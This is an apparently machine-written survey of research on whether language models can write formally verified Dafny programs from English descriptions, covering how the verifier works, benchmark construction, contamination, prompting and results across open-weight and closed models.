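# Evaluating open-weight language models on writing formally verified Dafny programs from natural-language requirements

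## Dafny, its verifier and the models tested

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, a tool that tries to prove, before a program runs, that the code meets its written specification. A proof covers all inputs, whereas testing checks only some of them. Rustan Leino designed the language at Microsoft Research, and Amazon now supports its development. Amazon Web Services runs authorization code that its engineers wrote in Dafny.

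Proofs of this kind take a great deal of expert labour. The one for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took eleven person-years, according to *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2024). Language models might do some of that work, and the verifier would catch the errors in their code, which often looks right when it isn't. Misu and colleagues were the first to measure how often a model could turn a short English description into a verified Dafny method. They used GPT-4 and PaLM-2, which outsiders can use only through their makers' online services. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) measured the same thing for seven open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, using longer problems from programming contests.

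### Specification, code and proof annotations

A Dafny program contains a specification, executable code and proof annotations. The specification consists of preconditions and postconditions. Preconditions begin with the keyword `requires` and state what must be true when a method (Dafny's word for a procedure) starts. Postconditions begin with `ensures` and state what must be true when it returns. The executable code consists of ordinary variables, assignments, loops and `if` statements. Proof annotations, which include loop invariants, assertions, lemmas and termination measures, help the verifier complete a proof and don't affect what the program computes. Dafny leaves out the specification and proof annotations when it compiles a verified program to Java, Python or another language.

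A method that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n has all of these ingredients. It follows an example from Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*:

```dafny
method SumTo(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires 0 <= n
  ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  s := 0;
  var k := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant 0 <= k <= n
    invariant s == k * (k + 1) / 2
  {
    k := k + 1;
    s := s + k;
  }
  assert k == n;
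}
```

The sign `:=` assigns a value and `==` tests for equality. The `requires` and `ensures` lines are the specification, under which the result s must equal n(n+1)/2, the standard formula for the sum, for any non-negative n. The two `invariant` lines and the `assert` line are proof annotations, and the rest is code. Even in this small program, half of the working lines are there only for the verifier. Misu and colleagues count six such lines and five lines of code in a method that finds the smallest element of an array.

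### From program text to proof

Dafny first parses the file and checks its names and types. A program that fails these checks never reaches the proof stage, and according to the Dafny reference manual, errors in an early phase typically hide later ones. If the file passes, Dafny translates it into Boogie, an intermediate language designed for building verifiers. The tool then generates verification conditions from the Boogie version. These are logical formulas that together imply that the code meets its specification. It sends them to Z3, an automatic theorem prover known as an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. Z3 searches for values of the variables that would make a condition false. If it can show that no such values exist, it has proved the condition.

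According to the Dafny guide to verification, the verifier must prove that every postcondition holds when the method returns, every assertion holds where it occurs, and every precondition holds wherever other code calls the method. It must also prove that array indices stay in range, divisors are not zero, and loops end. It may assume facts such as the method's own preconditions at the start of its body, and each assertion from the point where it occurs onwards.

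A tool can turn assignments into logic by substitution. For a condition to hold after `x := Y`, the same condition with Y in place of x must hold before it. Working backwards this way, the tool can convert a claim about the end of a method into a claim about its beginning that involves only logic and arithmetic.

This method fails on loops because the number of substitutions isn't known in advance. Loops therefore need an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass through its body. Course notes from the University of Maryland give the underlying rule, which goes back to the computer scientist Tony Hoare. Suppose P is the invariant and b is the loop's condition. If running the body with P and b both true always leaves P true, then a loop that starts with P true ends with P true and b false. The verifier can therefore check one arbitrary pass instead of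 every pass.

### The sum from 1 to n, step by step

The invariant for `SumTo` is that the counter $k$ stays in range ($0 \le k \le n$) and $s$ holds the sum of the numbers up to $k$ ($s = k(k+1)/2$).

On entry to the loop, k and s are both 0. The second part becomes $0 = 0 \cdot 1/2$, which is true. The first becomes $0 \le 0 \le n$, which holds because of the precondition `requires 0 <= n`. Without that precondition, the verifier would have to allow for n = −3, for which the loop never runs and s stays 0, while the formula gives 3.

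Next comes preservation. Suppose that the invariant holds and that k < n, so that the body runs. It raises k by one and then adds the new k to s. Substituting backwards through those two assignments, the verifier arrives at this condition for the second part of the invariant:

$$0 \le k \le n,\;\; k < n,\;\; s = \frac{k(k+1)}{2} \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; s + (k+1) = \frac{(k+1)(k+2)}{2}$$

Putting the known value of s into the right-hand equation gives

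$$\frac{k(k+1)}{2} + (k+1) = \frac{k(k+1) + 2(k+1)}{2} = \frac{(k+1)(k+2)}{2}$$

which is what the condition demands. (Dafny's division of whole numbers discards any remainder, but one of k and k+1 is always even, so there is none.) The range is safe as well: if k < n and both are whole numbers, then k + 1 is at most n.

When the loop exits, its condition is false, so $k \ge n$. The invariant also guarantees $k \le n$, so $k = n$, which is the assertion on the last line. Substituting $n$ for $k$ in $s = k(k+1)/2$ gives the postcondition. To prove termination, Dafny needs a quantity that decreases on every iteration and cannot decrease forever. For a loop with the condition `k < n`, it tries $n - k$ by default. That works here, so the program needs no explicit termination measure.

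Without the two `invariant` lines, Dafny rejects the program, although the code is otherwise unchanged and still returns 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 for n from 0 to 4. The Dafny tutorial explains that, after a loop, the verifier can use only the invariants and the fact that the loop's condition has failed. The verifier does keep what it had established about variables that the loop never assigns, such as n, but the loop assigns both k and s. This leaves only $n \ge 0$ and $k \ge n$. The values n = 2, k = 2, s = 7 satisfy both conditions but violate the postcondition, so the verifier cannot prove the program correct, even though no run could produce those values.

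Deleting either invariant causes an error, but the location of the error depends on which one is deleted. Without the invariant about s, Dafny can still prove `k == n` but reports an error at the postcondition. Without the invariant about the range of k, Dafny cannot rule out that the counter overshot n. For example, n = 2, k = 5, s = 15 is consistent with all the remaining conditions. Dafny then reports the error at the assertion and accepts the postcondition, because it assumes an assertion holds in the code that follows, even if the proof failed. An error may therefore appear somewhere other than where a line is missing, which matters a good deal when a language model has to repair its program from the error messages.

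### Proved, not proved, timed out

By default, Dafny puts everything it must prove about one method into a single batch and sends it to Z3. The batch can succeed, fail or time out. The verifier accepts a program when every batch succeeds, which means the program meets the specification it contains, whatever that specification is. After a failure, Dafny prints the location of the claim and what it was trying to prove there. After a timeout, it names only the method, unless the user has asked for smaller batches, so a person or model trying to repair the program has much less information.

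Neither a failure nor a timeout shows that the program is wrong. The tutorial gives two main causes of verification errors: the code and the specification disagree, or they agree and the verifier cannot find the proof. Telling these apart can be hard, partly because no algorithm can decide every statement that involves products of variables, or every statement with quantifiers ("for all", "there exists"). Z3 relies on rules of thumb for both and often stops without an answer. The sum contains a product of variables, k(k+1), but expanding the brackets is enough to handle it.

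Results can also change for reasons unrelated to the mathematics. Z3 makes many arbitrary choices during its search, and the names or order of definitions in the file can influence them, so a proof that previously worked may fail after a small edit. Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, found a related problem with large programs: each claim verified in isolation, but the file as a whole still failed. A test that counts accepted programs will therefore miss some correct ones.

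### Three tasks under one name

Researchers use the phrase "writes verified Dafny" for tasks that require quite different amounts of work from the model. In an annotation task, the model gets the specification and the code and writes only the proof annotations, which for `SumTo` would be the two invariants. In a given-specification task, it gets the `requires` and `ensures` lines and writes the code and the annotations. In a whole-program task, it gets a sentence such as "return the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n" and writes everything, including the specification. Misu et al. and Erfan et al. both set whole-program tasks.

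Scores from different tasks are not directly comparable. Breen and colleagues built AxDafny, a system in which a commercial language model revises its program after each round of verifier errors, and tested it on two of the three tasks. It scored 92.7% on DafnyBench, an annotation benchmark of 782 programs, and 56.4% on their own collection of 250 contest problems with ready-made specifications. The contest problems are harder, which must account for some of the gap, so even one system's results cannot isolate the effect of the task.

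Whole-program scores are even harder to interpret. The model has more to write, and a mistake anywhere can make the program fail. But the model also chooses what the verifier has to prove. A model that wrote `ensures s >= 0` for the sum would face a far easier proof than one that wrote the formula, yet a score based on verifier acceptance would count the two equally. Accepting a program whose specification is missing or too weak to express the request is called vacuous verification. In the other two tasks the specification is fixed in advance, so the model can't make the proof easier by weakening it. A whole-program score of 60% could therefore reflect more or less skill than a score of 60% with a given specification.

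### Why open-weight models, and which ones

Erfan and colleagues give control and privacy as reasons to prefer open-weight models. A laboratory can host them on its own machines, set their parameters and output limits, and keep its code in-house. Cost is another reason, because the laboratory pays for hardware but no provider charges it for each query. Misu and colleagues, who used commercial services, cut their pool of 345 problems to a random 228 to stay within budget. Erfan and colleagues logged more than 19,000 runs on one server with four 48 GB graphics cards.

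An experiment on a hosted model can be repeated only while the provider keeps that model available. Misu and colleagues note that OpenAI discontinued the interfaces through which programs could query Codex, an early code-writing model, and suggested that researchers move to its successors. A downloaded model stays the same, although its answers still vary between runs if the user turns on random sampling. Having the parameters also lets researchers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, in this case Dafny programs.

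Erfan and colleagues tested these seven models. Size is the number of parameters, and the context window is the number of tokens (word fragments) a model can take into account at once.

| Model | Maker | Size | Context window | Category in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 120 billion | 131,000 | General |
| Qwen 3.6-35B-A3B | Alibaba | 35 billion | 256,000 | Agentic |
| Gemma 4-31B | Google | 31 billion | 256,000 | Multimodal |
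| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | Alibaba | 30 billion | 160,000 | Coding |
| Codestral-22B-v0.1 | Mistral AI | 22 billion | 32,000 | Coding |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI | 20 billion | 128,000 | General |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | Alibaba | 9 billion | 262,000 | General |

Erfan and colleagues give the range as 4 to 176 billion parameters, but the models they list range from 9 to 120 billion. Parameter count is a rough guide to how much computation a model needs, because some models use only part of their network for each token. Qwen 3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model, uses about 3 billion parameters per token.

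Some language models can do more in Dafny than any of these seven. Wesselink and colleagues used two closed models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, to verify 37 complex algorithms, many of them within hours to a few days. These included the Hopcroft–Tarjan triconnectivity test, a notoriously intricate graph algorithm. However, the conditions were very different, because a person reviewed and approved each specification before the proof work began and stayed available to redirect it.

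### How little Dafny there is to learn from

All language models, open or closed, have been trained on very little Dafny. Breen and colleagues searched GitHub on 26 June 2026 and found about 120,000 Dafny files and 400 million Python files, or some 3,300 Python files for each Dafny file. Repository counts show a similar gap. Misu and colleagues found 188 Dafny repositories, while Erfan and colleagues report about 779, compared with more than 5 million for Java and Python.

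Models can make up part of the shortfall from other languages, because algorithms such as sorting work the same way in Dafny. Specifications and loop invariants have no counterpart in ordinary Python, so models depend more on Dafny files to learn them, and not all of those files are good examples. Version 4 of the language, released in February 2023, broke compatibility with version 3 in places, so older files can contain syntax that a current verifier rejects. Erfan and colleagues ran version 4.11.0. Examples for the whole-program task are even scarcer. None of the 188 repositories that Misu and colleagues found included a plain-English statement of what its code was supposed to do.

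## How natural-language problems are turned into Dafny tasks

Misu and colleagues took their problems from MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a Google collection of about 1,000 Python exercises for beginners, because no Dafny programs came with plain-English requests. Later teams have started from programming contests, verification competitions or existing Dafny code. The source affects how much a model has to work out for itself and whether there is a correct specification to compare with its answer.

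### Python exercises in Dafny

Misu and colleagues started with 427 MBPP exercises whose solutions people had already checked by hand. They dropped 82 that depended on Python's own data types or libraries, then randomly selected 228 of the remaining 345. They kept 50 of those as worked examples and used the other 178 as test problems.

For each of the 178 problems, the researchers translated the description, the method signature (its name, parameters and return types) and three tests into Dafny by hand. They wrote no solutions or specifications. A typical description is one sentence, such as a request to find the longest run of uppercase characters in a string. Depending on the prompt, a model received the description alone, the description with the signature and tests, or the description with five similar worked examples.

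One of the tests asserts that the answer for `GeMKSForGERksISBESt` is 5, the length of ISBES. When code calls a method, the verifier uses only that method's specification, so it could not prove this assertion for a method without postconditions. But Misu and colleagues put the tests in the prompt as guidance, and they had no reference specifications, so they had to read each verified program to judge whether it captured the request.

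The 50 worked examples took much more effort, because each needed a specification, code and a finished proof. Two of the researchers spent about 220 hours on them, more than four hours per program, even with the Python solutions to work from. They later released these 50 together with 103 of GPT-4's solutions. Other researchers have since used the collection for different tasks. In *DafnyPro* (2026), models receive the specification and code of the MBPP programs and write only the annotations, so interpreting a score "on MBPP-Dafny" requires knowing which task the model had.

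In *Can LLMs Enable Verification in Mainstream Programming?*, Shefer, Engel and colleagues (2025) translated 132 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a widely used Python test set from OpenAI, and wrote a reference program for each. The translation took several people several weeks. The team left out the other problems partly for lack of time, and partly because some needed features that Dafny doesn't support and others would have had specifications that duplicated the code.

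Shefer and colleagues' experiments include two whole-program tasks, both of which give the model a description and a signature. In the easier task, the model also receives the helper functions that the reference specification uses, such as `prod`, which defines the product of a sequence, while in the harder one it must write its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model, solved 80 problems (61%) with the helper functions and 38 (29%) without them. A problem counted as solved if any of five runs succeeded, with up to five repairs allowed in each run.

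That's a large difference for a few lines of context, but some of it comes from how the programs were checked. A program counted only if its specification implied the reference specification. If the model had defined its own product function, Dafny had to prove that it agreed with the reference function, and it sometimes failed to do so even though the two were equivalent.

Running HumanEval's ordinary tests avoids the need to write reference specifications, but the tests check only some inputs. *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* (2025) describes a prototype that used Dafny as an intermediate language to solve HumanEval's Python problems. Testing the solutions this way allowed all 164 problems to be included. The prototype produced candidate solutions for 144 of them, and 127 passed every test.

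### Sixty contest problems

Erfan and colleagues considered these exercises too small, noting that the requests in earlier Dafny sets rarely exceed 50 words. For their own set, NL2VC-60 (from "NaturalLanguage2VerifiedCode"), they used problems from the UVa Online Judge, a University of Valladolid site that hosts thousands of contest problems and automatically judges submitted solutions. UVa problems average more than 179 words.

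The 60 problems were chosen by acceptance rate and number of submissions, which ranged from about 27,000 to over 370,000 per problem. These figures were meant to indicate practical relevance and to help exclude trivial or obscure tasks. Popularity probably doesn't exclude trivial problems, though, since easy ones attract beginners.

Next they rewrote each description by hand to remove what they call "presentation flavor": input formats, the number of test cases, and limits on the size of the numbers. They show the result for UVa problem 11172, Relational Operators, summarized here:

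| Part | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Decide whether the first of two numbers is greater than, less than or equal to the second | Unchanged |
| Input | A number t below 15, then t lines with two integers each, all between −1,000,000,000 and 1,000,000,000 | Two integers, a and b |
| Output | For each input line, one line with `>`, `<` or `=` | One of `>`, `<` or `=` |
| Sample input | The number 3, then three pairs | The same three pairs, without the 3 |
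| Sample output | `<`, `>`, `=` | Unchanged |

The input line in the new version describes one pair of integers, but the sample still has three pairs and three answers. A model given both could reasonably write a method that takes a sequence of pairs. A signature with two integer parameters would remove the ambiguity, so some of the benefit of providing a signature may come from clarifying the request.

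The problem is also very easy. This Dafny program solves it:

```dafny
method Compare(a: int, b: int) returns (r: char)
  ensures a < b ==> r == '<'
  ensures a > b ==> r == '>'
  ensures a == b ==> r == '='
{
  if a < b { r := '<'; }
  else if a > b { r := '>'; }
  else { r := '='; }
}
```

The arrow `==>` means "implies". There is no loop, so there are no invariants to find, and the specification is the code in another notation. Shefer and colleagues excluded HumanEval problems for that reason. Relational Operators is also shorter than the average of 179 words, at roughly 120 words before the rewriting and 90 after it. That average appears to describe the problems as UVa posts them, so the models probably read less.

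Other problems in this style demand much more. Erfan and colleagues open their paper with UVa 11934, Magic Formula, in which the program must count the whole numbers x from 0 to L for which $ax^2 + bx + c$ is divisible by d. The postcondition says that the result equals the size of a set:

$$\text{result} = \bigl|\{x \in \mathbb{Z} : 0 \le x \le L,\; d \text{ divides } ax^2 + bx + c\}\bigr|$$

The code is a short loop that adds one to a counter whenever it finds such an x. The proof needs an invariant that relates the counter to the part of the set the loop has covered. The program printed in the paper has an invariant for the range of x but none for the counter, so Dafny could not prove the postcondition, just as it cannot verify `SumTo` without the invariant about s. A working version needs at least the counter invariant, and perhaps a lemma about how the set grows.

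Work of this kind is why the reference programs took nearly six person-hours each. Erfan and colleagues wrote one for each of the 60 problems, spending about 300 person-hours on the programs and 50 more on settling disagreements. They then ran the programs on inputs from uDebug, a site where competitive programmers share test data. uDebug's *Relational Operators* page lists seven inputs from different users. Because these inputs are formatted for the contest version of the problem, a tester has to split them into separate pairs before a method like `Compare` can use them.

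Each finished item has a rewritten description, a signature, a reference program and a set of tests. Erfan and colleagues say one purpose of the reference programs is to serve as worked examples in prompts, as in the work of Misu and colleagues, but none of the three prompt templates they print contains an example. For the main comparison, they drew 11 of the 60 problems at random.

### What the rewriting removes

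Dropping the contest's input format is reasonable because code that reads numbers from a file is tedious to verify and has little to do with the problem. A Dafny method can take two integers as parameters instead.

Removing the limits on the inputs from a problem description can matter, because they are preconditions in a formal specification. Relational Operators doesn't need them, since Dafny's `int` type has no maximum and the comparison works for integers of any size. But the reference program for Magic Formula requires d > 0 and L ≥ 0. Dafny must rule out division by zero, so a model would have to guess the limit on d if the description omitted it. Turning such limits into `requires` lines is a large part of writing a specification, and rewriting the description may do some of that work for the model or make it impossible.

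Limits on input size also indicate how fast a program has to be. A method that tries every possibility may be fast enough for a thousand inputs but too slow for a billion, and the verifier will accept it in either case. Breen and colleagues kept the original time limits of their 250 contest problems for a separate run of the compiled code.

Erfan and colleagues overstate how realistic their problems are when they say they "fully reflect real-world software requirements". UVa problems are longer than MBPP exercises, and a model has to pick the task out of some surrounding prose. But a contest author writes for thousands of strangers and an automatic judge, so the statement has to be complete and every input must have a definite correct output. People who commission software often leave cases out, contradict each other or change their minds, and the new code usually has to fit a system that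 already exists. NL2VC-60 doesn't test whether a model can handle these difficulties. Success on it would show that a model can formalize a clear, self-contained request, which is still a good deal more than completing a proof.

### Verification contests and existing Dafny code

*VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) takes harder problems from VerifyThis, an annual competition in which people write specifications, programs and proofs. It divides 41 challenges from 2011 to 2024, each designed for a 90-minute session, into 154 tasks. The model receives a natural-language description, often with pseudocode, and works in one of seven verification tools, including Dafny. It does the tasks of each challenge in order and carries its last answer forward, so an early mistake can make later answers wrong.

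After five attempts per task, the best model in Dafny, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had programs accepted for 17 of the 154 tasks. Among the open-weight models, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek V3 had four each and Qwen 2.5-72B had one. These models are now old, so the results are a better measure of the tasks' difficulty than of what open-weight models can do today. Deng and colleagues also had no independent check on the specifications, because they asked each model to judge whether its own program matched the request.

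In *SkillForge*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction. They started with existing Dafny code (42 examples from tutorials and exercises for the standard library, 86 from DafnyBench and 50 from GitHub projects) and wrote a description for each example. This guarantees a reference program without hundreds of hours of proof work. But the person writing the description had the formal answer at hand, which makes it easy to mention exactly the conditions that the specification needs. Of the 178 examples, 62 are simple definitions without loops.

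### Have the models seen the problems before?

If a model's training data included a test problem or its solution, its score may partly measure memory. Researchers call this contamination. Misu and colleagues thought it likely that GPT-4 and PaLM-2 had trained on MBPP and its Python solutions, but argued that no Dafny versions existed. Erfan and colleagues likewise state that nobody had published Dafny solutions to the UVa problems, and add that ordinary contest solutions in C++ or Python contain no specifications or loop invariants for a model to copy.

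The argument holds for the proof annotations but is much weaker for the algorithm. Solutions to UVa problems are easy to find. For example, a 2017 blog post, *UVa Online Judge Challenge "11172"*, quotes the description of Relational Operators and then gives a Java solution. Choosing problems by number of submissions favours those with the most solutions online. The rewriting does little to disguise them, since the new description still begins "Some operators checks about the relationship", repeating the original's grammatical error. Both initial prompts also have a field for a problem ID. If that field held the UVa number, the models received the same label people use when posting their solutions.

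So a high score on NL2VC-60 is evidence that a model can turn an algorithm it may already know into verified Dafny, a skill many programmers would find useful. The score does not measure how well the same model would do on an unfamiliar algorithm.

The defence also lasts only until models train on the published solutions. The MBPP solutions in Dafny have been public since 2024 and HumanEval-Dafny is on GitHub, so newer models may have trained on both. Models trained after NL2VC-60's release may have trained on it too. Much of the reference code in Liu and colleagues' set was public before they started building it.

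Automatic generation could supply new tasks faster than the old ones end up in models' training data. *Toward Automated, Contamination-free Dafny Benchmark Generation* (Wang, Scazzariello and colleagues, 2026) presents TACoDafny, a pipeline that turns task descriptions from online programming sites into Dafny programs with properties to verify. In preliminary results, it produced 76 programs from the first 200 problems on LeetCode, a programming practice site. Because the other 124 problems yielded nothing usable, the set may lean towards problems whose properties are easy to state and prove. Erfan and colleagues object that the method relies on a language model to write the tests, which makes the check circular.

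"Contamination-free" can only describe the Dafny programs, because LeetCode's problems and their solutions are widely available online. *Diversifying to Verify* (2026), which builds tasks from LeetCode problems for another verification tool, Why3, does not claim to be contamination-free and acknowledges that models may have seen the descriptions, algorithms and Python solutions. It mainly compares different programs for the same problem, and familiarity with the problem should distort that comparison less than it distorts an absolute score.

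The table covers sets in which the model writes the specification from a natural-language request, and sets that could be used this way. It omits three sets that give the model a formal specification: DafnyBench (Loughridge, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the Dafny part of *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), and the contest set of Breen and colleagues.

| Set | What the model receives | Size | Typical length of the request | Who wrote the reference specification |
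|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP test set, Misu and colleagues | Description; in some prompts also a signature and tests, or worked examples | 178 | One sentence | Nobody |
| HumanEval-Dafny, Shefer and colleagues | Description and signature, with or without helper functions | 132 | Short description | The researchers |
| VerifyThisBench, Deng and colleagues | Description, often with pseudocode | 154 tasks | Part of a 90-minute challenge | Nobody |
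| TACoDafny, Wang and colleagues | LeetCode description, if used as a whole-program task | 76 | Not reported | An automated pipeline |
| NL2VC-60, Erfan and colleagues | Rewritten description, with or without a signature | 60 | Over 179 words, apparently before rewriting | The researchers |
| SkillForge test set, Liu and colleagues | Description written for existing code | 178 | Not reported | Mostly the authors of the existing code |

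## Prompting once, with and without a method signature

Misu and colleagues compared three prompts in 2024, and Erfan and colleagues reused two of them for the open-weight models. The prompt that both teams call "contextless" contains only the problem description, and the signature prompt adds the method signature. Neither prompt includes feedback from the verifier, although the model may get several independent attempts. The score verify@5, for example, is the share of problems for which Dafny accepts at least one of five attempts.

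### What the prompts contain

In the description-only template, Erfan and colleagues tell the model that it is a Dafny expert, ask for only raw Dafny code, and then give a problem ID and the rewritten description. The signature template adds a field for the method signature. The paraphrase below is filled in for the Relational Operators problem, using the signature from the `Compare` program shown earlier because Erfan and colleagues don't print theirs.

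```text
You know Dafny well. Reply with Dafny code only.
Write one Dafny source file for this task.
Problem ID: (the problem's ID)
Description: Find out whether the first of two values is greater
    than, less than or equal to the second.
    Input: two integers, a and b.
    Output: one of the operators >, < and =.
    Sample input: 10 20, then 20 10, then 10 10
    Sample output: <, then >, then =
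Signature: method Compare(a: int, b: int) returns (r: char)
```

The description-only prompt is the same prompt without the last line, which specifies that the answer should be a method that handles one pair of numbers at a time and returns a single character instead of printing one.

Misu and colleagues used similar wording, with two important differences. Their description-only prompt already asks for "a method in Dafny" that performs the task, and their signature prompt includes the three tests. Erfan and colleagues mention accompanying tests when stating their research question, but their printed template has no separate field for them.

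None of these four prompts asks for a specification or mentions that the program has to verify. A model that replies with ordinary code and no `ensures` clause has followed its instructions, and Dafny will often accept the result because there is little to prove.

### GPT-4 and PaLM-2 in 2024

Misu and colleagues began with a pilot on the 50 problems they had solved by hand. Open-weight models of the time (Meta's LLaMA and Code Llama, and Salesforce's CodeT5+) failed to write a single syntactically correct Dafny method with a specification. GPT-4 wrote verified methods for 16 of the problems and PaLM-2 for 7, so the main experiment used only those two models.

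Two of the researchers read every accepted program for the 178 test problems and graded its postconditions. A strong postcondition captures exactly the outputs the request allows, a weak one also admits wrong outputs, and a wrong one describes a different task. For example, when asked to interleave three sequences, GPT-4 wrote a postcondition that fixed only the length of the result, which is weak because it allows the elements to come in any order.

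| Model | Prompt | Accepted, first attempt | Accepted, five attempts | Of these, with a postcondition | Of these, with a strong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Description only | 58 | 104 | 56 | 34 |
| GPT-4 | Signature and tests | 59 | 95 | 30 | 18 |
| GPT-4 | Retrieved worked examples | 86 | 114 | 114 | 103 |
| PaLM-2 | Description only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM-2 | Signature and tests | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
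| PaLM-2 | Retrieved worked examples | 30 | 52 | 52 | 35 |

People usually quote the GPT-4 results as 19%, 10% and 58%. Those figures come from the last column, and each is the product of three rates:

$$\frac{\text{strong}}{\text{all}} = \frac{\text{accepted}}{\text{all}} \times \frac{\text{with postcondition}}{\text{accepted}} \times \frac{\text{strong}}{\text{with postcondition}}$$

The product is 0.58 × 0.54 × 0.61, or 19%, for the description alone and 0.53 × 0.32 × 0.60, or 10%, for the signature prompt. Nearly all of the drop comes from the middle rate, because GPT-4 left out the postconditions more often when it had a signature and tests. If it had included them as often as before, the signature prompt would have produced about 31 strong solutions instead of 18.

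The share of programs with postconditions also fell among the rejected programs, from about 66% with the description alone to 28% with the signature. This suggests GPT-4 was writing fewer postconditions, so the drop among accepted programs can't be explained only by programs without postconditions being easier to verify.

PaLM-2, by contrast, had no programs accepted with the description alone and 12 accepted with the signature, though only one of the 12 had a postcondition. Misu and colleagues conclude that the extra context reduced the performance of both models, but their own PaLM-2 results don't support this.

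### Retrieving worked examples

The third prompt used the 50 hand-written programs. Misu and colleagues had noticed that methods with similar signatures and postconditions tend to need similar solutions, so they wanted to show the model examples whose specifications resembled the one it would have to write. The difficulty is that nobody has that specification yet. They got around this by asking the model to draft it first:

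1. A script picks the three hand-written problems whose descriptions are most similar to the new one.
2. The model sees those three descriptions, each with its signature and its postconditions in plain English, and drafts a signature and postconditions for the new problem.
3. The script uses this draft to look up the five most similar methods among the 50.
4. The model sees these five as worked examples, followed by the new problem, and writes the program.

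To measure similarity, an OpenAI embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with related meanings point in similar directions. The script compares two vectors u and v by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means that the texts are close in meaning.

Each worked example has the same four steps: the signature, the preconditions, the postconditions, and the code with its formal specification and annotations. For the problem of finding the longest run of uppercase letters, one example was a method that checks whether a word contains a "z". Its postconditions, first written in English, require the result to be true if the string contains "z" or "Z" and false otherwise. The finished Dafny method follows, with its loop invariants. Unlike the earlier prompts, this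 one mentions specifications, and it tells the model that it is good at preconditions, postconditions and invariants.

Every program either model wrote in response had a postcondition, including those that failed to verify. Of GPT-4's 114 accepted programs, the researchers graded 103 as strong, 3 as weak and 8 as wrong. Its invariants also improved. Among accepted programs with postconditions and loops, 51 of 57 had strong invariants, compared with 10 of 27 when the prompt had only the description. GPT-4 also wrote helper functions and predicates, which it had never done in accepted programs under the other two prompts. About half of its preconditions were unnecessary under every prompt. For example, some required that an array not be null, which Dafny's types already guarantee.

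The retrieval prompt tripled the number of strong solutions, but acceptance rose only from 104 to 114, so the prompt helped mostly by getting GPT-4 to write specifications and to write them well. Misu and colleagues never tested the similarity search, the four steps and the five complete example programs separately, so it is unknown which of them produced the improvement. A fixed set of five examples, or one sentence asking for postconditions, might have achieved much of it.

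Some evidence suggests that examples can also have the opposite effect. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) reran the 2025 prototype that used Dafny as an intermediate language, but with Claude Opus 4.7, a much newer closed model. The prompt includes an example with a method header that has no postcondition, plus a `Main` method full of `expect` tests, which Dafny checks at run time but assumes to be true during verification. On HumanEval, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no `ensures` clause. Even a model that can write postconditions will apparently leave them out if the prompt's example has none.

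### The seven open-weight models

Erfan and colleagues ran both prompts on their 11 problems at five temperature settings, which control how random the model's choices are. The table shows the most problems each model solved at any one temperature.

| Model | Description only, first attempt | Description only, five attempts | Signature, first attempt | Signature, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
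| Qwen 3.5-9B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 3 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Codestral-22B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.6-35B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Erfan and colleagues write that five models scored zero when given only the description. Their results table shows four, because Qwen 3.6-35B solved two problems at two temperatures and one problem at two others.

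Reporting each model's best result across five temperatures overstates the performance of every model, some more than others. Qwen 3.5-9B has the highest score, with 8 problems solved, but it reached that at only one temperature and solved between 2 and 5 at the rest. GPT-OSS-120B solved 6 or 7 at every temperature, and 5 or 6 on the first attempt. The larger model is the better choice of the two, provided the hardware can run it.

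Pooling the results across all models and temperatures avoids picking the best setting. This gives 385 combinations of model, problem and temperature. On the first attempt, the models solved 12 of them (3%) with the description alone and 117 (30%) with a signature. Within five attempts, they solved 35 (9%) and 168 (44%). The percentages are rough because there are only 11 problems, but a nearly tenfold difference on first attempts is too large to be due to chance.

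Most of the improvement from adding a signature came from models that had scored at or near zero without one. Gemma, the only model that did reasonably well without a signature, gained little. Its best score rose from 6 to 7, but with three attempts per problem, its total over the five temperatures fell from 20 to 19.

The one-, three- and five-attempt scores come from separate runs. With the description alone and a temperature of 0.4, Gemma solved five problems when given three attempts but only three problems when given five, which would be impossible if the five attempts included the other three.

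### The effect of temperature

A language model chooses each token by giving every candidate a score and turning the scores into probabilities. With $z_i$ as the score of candidate i and T as the temperature, the probability of choosing i is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If one candidate scores one point higher than another, the model picks it about 3.5 times as often at a temperature of 0.8 and about 148 times as often at 0.2. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring candidate, so repeated attempts should give the same program.

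These are the totals for the seven models, out of 77 (7 models times 11 problems):

| Prompt and attempts | T = 0.0 | T = 0.2 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.6 | T = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only, first attempt | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Description only, five attempts | 4 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Signature, first attempt | 23 | 25 | 22 | 23 | 24 |
| Signature, five attempts | 29 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 40 |

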